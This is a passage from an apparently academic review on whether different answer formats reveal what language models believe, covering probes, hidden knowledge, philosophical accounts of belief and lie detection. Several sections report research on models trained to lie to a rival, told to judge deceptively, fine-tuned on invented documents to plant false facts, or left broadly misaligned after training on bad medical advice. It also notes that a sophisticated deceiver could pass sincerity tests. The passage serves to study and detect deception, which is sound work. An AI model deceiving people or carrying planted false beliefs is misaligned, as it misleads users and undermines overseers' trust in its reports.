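The smaller model's margins were usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but they all favored "YES". Moving the cutoff corrected most of the errors without access to hidden states. Four solved examples in the prompt worked about as well, mainly by shifting the margins toward "NO". The larger model also failed at the answering stage, writing neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 free responses.

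Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is a fair criticism of any study that compares a probe only with a model's verdicts. It doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares rankings, which don't depend on a cutoff.

The tasks may explain why one gap was so much larger. The logic problems contained everything the model needed, while the factual questions required it to recall a name. Gekhman and colleagues also drew their wrong answers from the model's own guesses, which are hard to reject. Ties may have widened the gap slightly too, because their measure, K, counts a tie as a failure. In the Volvo example, P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Counting that tie as half a success would raise the result from 5 to 5.5 of 8.

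### Does the same fact stay in the same place?

A stability measure shows how far a fact's hidden state moves when the question changes. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported such a measure for 16 models, using 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems. The original questions and their variants made up 76,766 prompts. The variants changed the wording, format, context or language, so each score reflects all four kinds of change, not format alone.

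Their method has five steps:

1. Record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model answers, and convert it to a space in which different layers can be compared.
2. Average the states for all prompts that ask about one item under one kind of change.
3. Use other items to find the shift, rotation and scaling that best map the changed prompts back to the original questions, and apply this correction to the item.
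4. Measure the remaining distance between the item's corrected state and its original state. Divide it by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, such as two people's native languages.
5. Take the median of this drift *d* over the four kinds of change, average it over the last quarter of the layers, and calculate stability = 1 / (1 + *d*).

The correction matters because a new format moves every item in much the same way. For instance, all multiple-choice prompts might share a component unrelated to the particular fact. This shared movement made up 93–96% of the squared distance. The remaining 4–7% corresponds to roughly a fifth to a quarter of the distance before squaring.

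A stability of 0.5 means that, even after the correction, an item drifted as far as the typical distance between two different items. Nine of the 16 models averaged less than 0.5 on facts, so their average drift was larger than that distance. A probe that relies on a fact's exact position in the hidden states would have trouble with drift this large.

Stability was also related to accuracy on a new kind of change. Shi and colleagues took items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly in their original form, calculated stability from three kinds of change, and tested accuracy on a fourth. Accuracy was 84% for stable items and 66% for unstable ones.

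This difference does not show that instability causes errors, because obscure facts are probably both less stable and easier to get wrong. Another test suggests that stability adds little to predictions based on the outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, predicting failures from output features alone gave an AUROC of 0.715, and adding the stability of each item raised it only to 0.717. Adding a second measure, of whether the distances between items keep the same order, raised it to 0.733.

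Larger models did not have steadily more stable facts, as the average scores for each family show. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family and sizes | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 14, 32) | 0.355 | 0.407 | 0.445 | 0.394 |
| OLMo-2 (1, 7, 13, 32) | 0.302 | 0.455 | 0.562 | 0.440 |
| Gemma-3 (1, 4, 12, 27) | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.519 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3 (1, 3, 8, 70) | 0.427 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.638 |

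Stability rose with every increase in model size only in the Llama family. The largest Qwen and OLMo models were more accurate on facts than the next size down, but less stable. A model's wrong answer can also be very stable, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

The measure may partly capture the answer the model is about to give. When the researchers replaced a late-layer state from a changed prompt with the one from the original question, the model gave the target answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different item of the same kind. In the middle layers, the two rates were almost equal. Late states therefore carry information about the particular answer, but the model may already have retrieved it by then. A late state that stays similar across prompts could reflect a consistent response rather than consistent stored knowledge.

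### What else could a probe be reading?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and truth often coincides with some other feature of those examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can reverse a probe's result. In the paper's game, the prompt sets a secret value to 0 or 1, and the model should report it honestly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so we can't tell from those conversations which of the two a probe trained on them has learned.

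Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival conversations. It ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, as it would if it were reading the prescribed answer. If the model had stopped representing the truth, the probe would have scored about 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

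That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the value from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe could still read it, but only from much deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. In that version, no model both lied reliably to rivals and answered allies honestly.

The same ambiguity arises when a model judges facts. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements honestly or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly when told to be honest and 10% when told to be deceptive. Probes trained separately for each instruction could predict the requested verdict under both. But the requested verdict always matches the truth under the honest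 instruction and always contradicts it under the deceptive one, so the probes could have succeeded by reading either the truth or the answer the model was about to give.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model already answered correctly. They used the model's most likely answer as the right one and sampled the wrong one at a high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned only to recognize likely answers. But a probe that measured only output probability should not have ranked answers the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts above all its usual mistakes. This happened on 9% of questions, which is the best evidence that the probe detected more than output probability.

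Plausibility is harder to rule out, because a false statement often sounds odd. Villuri and colleagues found that in studies of models' own written answers, ten features of the visible text could match or beat a probe. To remove such cues, they made a maze task in which the model judged an ant's final position after a series of moves. Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the yes/no margin 0.59. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. A probe can therefore find information that plausibility doesn't supply, but it finds little when the model hasn't worked out the answer. For facts, ranking candidate answers to the same question reduces the effect of plausibility somewhat, since all the candidates are at least the right type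 of answer.

A probe's results may also depend on the format it was trained in. A probe has transferred successfully from statements to questions, but the evidence comes from one model. Training a new probe for each format can make the formats look more different than they are. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction and found that much of the apparent difference between them came from retraining. Probes trained separately on each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored 0.875 or higher on every version. Fixed probes can fail too. In another experiment, one fell to 0.282 on a new task, where a retrained probe reached 1.000. A study of formats should therefore report results from both fixed and retrained probes.

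A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Jayabahu shifted Gemma's hidden states along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to the rival became truthful. Circuit studies likewise found information in hidden states many layers before it affected the answer.

### How far a probe escapes the format

A probe that ranks candidate answers avoids several causes of disagreement between formats. The model doesn't have to match an answer to a letter, a preference for "yes" has less effect, and different wordings of the right answer don't compete for probability. Internal readings are therefore most useful for detecting failures in the answering stage, although Villuri and colleagues show that output scores can often detect them too.

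Probes help less with retrieval, because the model still reads a prompt in some format, and that format affects which facts reach the hidden states. In most of these experiments, the prompt also contained the candidate answer, which may have cued a fact that the model would not have retrieved from an open question. The hidden-knowledge results therefore fit the unequal-access account well, but a separate store used only for judging answers could also produce them.

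A better test would train one probe only on statements and short answers, then test it on multiple choice. The training set would include questions that the model answers wrongly, so that the truth and the model's answer differ. If the probe still ranked the right option highest when the model picked a wrong one, that would be strong evidence that the model represented the answer in a form shared between formats.

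Reading the hidden state before the format appears would avoid the problem more completely. Haller and colleagues cite earlier work that trained probes to predict how well a model would do on questions about a given subject. The hidden state at "Australia" doesn't depend on the text that follows. A probe on it could estimate how much the model has retrieved about the country, but not whether the model will find "Canberra" there when asked for the capital.

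## Does any format reveal what a model believes?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B answers no to "Do you think olives are fruit?" but completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit". The model may believe that olives are fruit and have answered the question wrongly. It may believe that they aren't and have finished the sentence with a familiar phrase, or it may have no belief about olives at all.

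The ambiguity of the word "fruit" may explain part of the conflict. Botanists classify olives as fruit but few cooks do, so a person could give both of Gemma's answers without changing their mind. Most conflicts between formats are harder to explain this way. To say what the model believes, we need either a reason to trust one format over the others or an account of belief that doesn't depend on choosing one.

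### The case for each format

Free generation offers no candidates, so a correct answer has to come from the model. It is therefore strong evidence of what the model believes, especially if it is long or unusual. A single common word is weaker evidence, and it would help to know how readily Gemma writes "fruit" after "Carrots are a kind of". A wrong answer is also weak evidence, because a model may recognize an answer it never writes, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

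Verification doesn't require the model to produce an answer, so a researcher can use it to test claims the model would never write. But many models lean toward yes or no, so one verdict means little until we know how the model judges similar claims. On claims about categories, Gemma's yes/no scores ranked a true claim above a false one 97% of the time. Either its "no" about olives is a real exception, or the score fell just below the cutoff for "yes".

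A list of options removes the lean toward yes or no, but it shows only which option the model favors, however slightly, and the model may not believe that option. If the list offered "fruit", "mineral" and "mammal", Gemma could pick "fruit" while treating olives as vegetables. Medical models made this kind of choice when they picked a wrong treatment from a list that didn't contain the right one.

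Probabilities show the degree of confidence that the other formats hide. For people, economists can even make honest reporting pay. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the Brier score, which pays someone who reports a probability *x* for a claim

1 − (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true, and 1 − *x*² if it is false

A person who is 60% sure can expect a payment of 0.76 by reporting 60% and 0.60 by reporting 100%. The expected payment is always highest when the person reports their real confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

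Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a medical diagnosis, then asked again, this time telling them their answers would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the first prompt, while Llama 4 Scout's changed much more. Either the first two models were already answering as they would under scoring, or the instruction gave them no incentive. In either case, a stated probability still depends on the wording of the request, as token probabilities do.

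Reading a model's internal states with a probe avoids the choice of words, but the probe has to be trained. It learns whatever its labels track, which may be plausibility or the expected answer, and it has transferred between formats in only a few tests. A probe can also leave it unclear what the model believes, because it can rank the right answer first and still score it as probably false, as happened with the Volvo bus.

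A response is most informative when it goes against the bias of its format. On the deduction puzzles, Gemma 7B said "yes" to most answers, whether they were correct or wrong. It was only 1.2 times as likely to say "yes" to a correct answer as to a wrong one, but roughly 19 times as likely to say "no" to a wrong answer as to a correct one. The 19 is imprecise because Gemma rejected only 1% of correct answers, but the difference is large. We can therefore give a "no" from this model a lot of weight and a "yes" almost none, even though both come from the same format.

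### Accounts that reject one true format

Some philosophers would say that the search for the right format is a mistake. On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a dispositionalist looks at all of an artificial system's behavioral dispositions and asks whether they are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

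The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that someone with only some of the dispositions that usually go with a belief can be in between believing and not believing. On this view, Gemma's two answers about olives both reflect its state of belief, and there is no hidden fact about which one it really believes. The view suits a model with patchy knowledge of a fact. But some responses should count for less than others. A person who answers "no" because they misheard the question still believes what they did before. Similarly, if a model says no to most questions worded a certain way, it seems that its "no" should count for less. A dispositionalist therefore still needs evidence about why the model gave each answer.

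*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether the answers of Claude and Mistral models respected logical entailment, and found that models could be consistent on the inputs tested. The paper acknowledges that this is evidence of belief only if one accepts question answering as the measure of belief. A model that answers questions consistently could still contradict those answers in every other format.

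Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it makes sense of its behavior as rational. On this view, deciding whether Gemma believes olives are fruit requires looking at more of its behavior. Suppose Gemma also writes that olive trees bear fruit, groups olives with peaches by botanical type, and answers no to many questions that begin "Do you think", even when the correct answer is yes. The best explanation would then be that it believes olives are fruit and has a habit of saying no. If it answered no only about olives and always listed them with vegetables, the belief that olives are not fruit would explain more of its behavior.

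*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that, if interpretationism is true, models' ability to refer to new things is direct evidence that they have beliefs and desires. Disagreement between formats is evidence against this conclusion, because it makes a model's behavior harder to explain with a single set of beliefs. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a simple bias can explain the disagreement.

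The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo offer a fragmented account, which describes an agent by the information available to it for each purpose. Many English speakers can't think of a word that ends in "-mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" does, so they have the information for one task and not the other. Gemma might similarly have the fact about olives available for completing a sentence but not for judging a claim. This comes close to the unequal-access account, though two separate stores could produce the same pattern. The weakness of the fragmented account is that it can fit any set of answers if every prompt counts as its own purpose. What the model believes for one prompt would then predict nothing about the next, so the purposes have to be broad enough to cover untried prompts.

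On one view, models have no beliefs to reveal. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. On this view, Gemma continued two different texts in two different ways, so its answers don't show that it holds conflicting beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans came to track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might also come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

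*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues more directly that models have beliefs. It reasons that models can correctly state the capital of France, so they know it, and that knowing something entails believing it. Disagreement between formats undermines the step from a correct answer to knowledge. If a model wrote "Paris" and then picked "Lyon" from a list, we would have to decide which answer to trust before we could say that it knew, and the argument gives no way to decide.

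Yetman (2025) takes a middle position in *Representation in large language models*, arguing that models use internal representations but staying neutral on whether these are beliefs. On this account, a state is a representation if it carries information about some feature of the world, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behavior. The behavior doesn't have to be successful. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time. Similarly, a model that reliably gives the wrong verdict on olives may have an accurate representation and misuse it.

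### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the representation should usually be right where the model ought to have true beliefs, because beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. Accuracy alone is too weak a test, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on settled facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences to the test, accuracy fell to 40–60%.

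Coherence means the readings should fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, a claim and its negation should get opposite ones, and the method should work on combinations of claims. Coherence alone can't identify belief either, since a method that picked up what most Westerners believe, instead of what the model believes, would also give fairly coherent readings.

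Uniformity means that one method of reading a model's beliefs should work across domains. Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind subjects such as cities and numbers, but the requirement extends naturally to formats. If a probe had to read one direction when the model writes an answer and the reverse direction when it judges one, they would count this as two methods. The requirement is partly practical, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that we have no systematic method of reading. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. A truth signal that appears at different layers in different formats could still be uniform if we had a general rule for finding the right layer.

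Use means that the model must rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifts its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that suggests it was using the representation. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs. True beliefs also help a model give misleading answers.

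Uniformity and use separate several explanations of the olive conflict. Suppose a researcher could read the truth value of "olives are fruit" under both prompts and alter it. The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Reading of "olives are fruit" | Effect of altering it | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| True under both prompts | The probabilities of both answers shift | One belief, with a bias toward "no" in the verdict |
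| True under both prompts | Only the written answer shifts | The model uses the information for writing and ignores it when judging |
| True only when the model completes the sentence | Only the written answer shifts | No uniform representation, because of separate stores or unequal access |
| True under neither prompt | Neither answer shifts | "Fruit" is a familiar ending and not a belief |

The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied resemble the second row, because they could write the right sum but didn't use it to judge a proposed solution. It would be odd to say either that these models didn't believe 5 + 8 = 13 or that they believed it without qualification. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria allow for such a case because use comes in degrees, but they don't set a minimum number of formats in which a model must use a representation for it to count as a belief.

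### Which measure predicts what a model does?

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that researchers could find stable beliefs from behavior alone, since models did little besides produce text. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether this was possible with newer models by checking whether one inferred number could predict many different outputs.

The study used 500 cases in each of three settings. The model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. It answered 16 separate prompts for every case. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked it to choose among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

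Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. The chance of a "yes" decision is then

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The constants α and β can differ between prompts. With α = 0.7 and β = 1, the model becomes more likely to act than not once *z* passes about 33%. To test the idea, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

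For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief was enough to describe these models in these settings.

The decisions were worded in three ways that should lead to the same choice. For a threshold of 33%, the model was either told to act above that probability, offered a bet that would win two points or lose one, or told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models acted at different levels of belief depending on the wording, and they often needed more confidence to place a bet. The strongest models showed little of this. A weaker model's contradictory answers could therefore come from applying a different cutoff to the same quantity for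 each wording, as the answering-stage account would predict.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured above chance. For example, if the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87%, the share would be 37 / 40, or about 93%, since chance is 50%. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their other answers.

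This is the best available case for trusting one format over the others, but it covers a limited kind of question. The prompts supplied most of the evidence, so the models had little to recall. Smolin and Wilder also used the stated probability to fix the scale of *z*, which may slightly favor that format, and they didn't compare it with free generation or a probe. A similar experiment on facts would infer the model's belief about each fact from several formats, then test which single format best predicts how the model uses that fact in a task.

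Yamin and colleagues tested the stated probability more strictly. If it reflects all the information the model has about a patient, the model's decision shouldn't add information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 are ill and only 10 of the others are, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out.

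They ran this test on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of task and model setting, the decisions contained information that the stated probability did not. Adding the decisions to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and 15% for Llama. The average reduction was clearly above zero only for Llama and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Decisions also generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Yamin and colleagues caution that passing their tests wouldn't prove that a report is sincere, since a sophisticated deceiver could pass them.

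Which format best predicts behavior can also depend on how researchers measure consistency. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asked models how a persona's traits would affect its behavior in a trust game, then compared the answers with what the persona did. Some prompts asked for the amount of money sent and others for a level of trust. Neither kind of prompt was better on both measures of consistency, and explaining the rules beforehand didn't help.

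The conflict is sharper for facts planted by training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. One method trained the model on about 40,000 invented documents that presented the false fact as true. They then tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged.

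Models trained on the documents usually used the facts in tasks and held to them when another model argued against them. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt also used the facts in tasks, but often gave them up when challenged. Testing these models only on tasks would have overstated how strongly they believed the facts. Some trained models also gave different answers in different tests. One trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

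No single format settles what that model believes about gravity. Its calculations best predict how it will solve the next physics problem, while its critique best predicts how it will check a textbook. If the most predictive format counted as the true one, the model would have a different belief for each purpose, as on the fragmented view. It is more useful to judge an attributed belief by how well it predicts behavior across many kinds of task. By that standard, the cake temperature is closer to a belief than the law of gravity is.

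A model can also reach a different view each time it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which a model might hold during one conversation, from lasting ones. If some beliefs last only for one conversation, a model can answer differently in two formats tested in separate conversations without contradicting itself. A fair comparison would then ask both questions after the same reasoning.

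### Saying something in character

A prompt can also ask a model to state what someone else believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model that speaks as someone from the past, such as Darwin, comes to treat the claims of that person's time as true. The study covered 10 historical figures and five typical people of past eras, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Each persona had 120 false statements that the person would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The controls were false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

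A prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time. The researchers also trained models on 300 in-character questions and answers, and with a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which teaches the model a written description of the character's outlook. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful views that can follow from training on something narrow. These models had been trained on bad medical advice.

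They used a truth probe, scaled so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones 1. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A further question tested whether the model would reason from the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
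| Questions and answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on simple examples spoke fluently in character but mostly backed down, often while still in character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that such role-play changes what a model says but barely changes its representation of truth, while the other two kinds of training change that representation more. Free generation under a role prompt is therefore poor evidence of belief. Behavior and internal readings are also more useful together, since models given Open Character Training defended claims as often as those with emergent misalignment, but their probe readings shifted less than half as much.

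The study's last row uses different claims from the others, including denials of historical atrocities, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The challenge also measures how readily a model backs down. Models trained on simple examples defended claims that were true both then and now only 65% of the time, so 14% is low, but the realistic maximum is below 100%.

The probe may also track more than truth, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. After simple character training, the false claims of the period scored 0.43 on average. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the typical false statement at 0. The probe may have been responding to how plausible the claims sounded. It was also sensitive to format. It was trained on plain statements, and in a chat format it separated true from false only in Llama's deeper layers, doing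 no better than chance in layers 24 to 30. Across individual claims, its scores correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the claim.

Finally, the researchers sampled each challenge once. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while models that researchers have fine-tuned on narrow tasks often do. It suggests that many of these research models are broken. If that applies here, the same model might reject some of the claims it defended if challenged again, and the results may not carry over to ordinary models.

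### Lies, errors and neither

A wrong answer is an error if the model believes it and a lie if the model believes something else and means to mislead. Both labels require a belief to compare the answer with. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to give a false answer, then asks about the same claim three times without pressure. If the three answers agree with each other but contradict the answer given under pressure, the benchmark counts that answer as a lie. If the three answers are inconsistent, it records that the model has no belief.

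This is a sensible safeguard, but its result depends on the format of the three questions. If all three were verification questions, Gemma might answer no each time, and a sentence that called olives fruit would look like a lie. If all three were sentences to complete, Gemma might call olives fruit each time, and its "no" to a verification question would look like a lie. Neither answer came from pressure to mislead, so it would be a mistake to call either one a lie.

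A test for lying should therefore compare answers in the same format with and without the pressure, and establish the belief in more than one format. Suppose a model says that olives are fruit whether it writes the answer, judges the claim or picks from a list. If it denies this only when the prompt rewards a denial, that is strong evidence of a lie. If it already denies the claim when asked to judge it without any reward, the same denial under pressure is not evidence of a lie. The extra text that adds the pressure could also change the answer by disturbing retrieval, so a control prompt of similar length that gives no reason to mislead would help.

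When nothing in the prompt rewards a false answer, "error" is usually the better word, but it covers two faults. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every format, it probably has a false belief, or something close to one, and needs different information. If it gives the right answer in only some formats, it has failed to retrieve or express the fact in the others, and correcting the fact may not help there.
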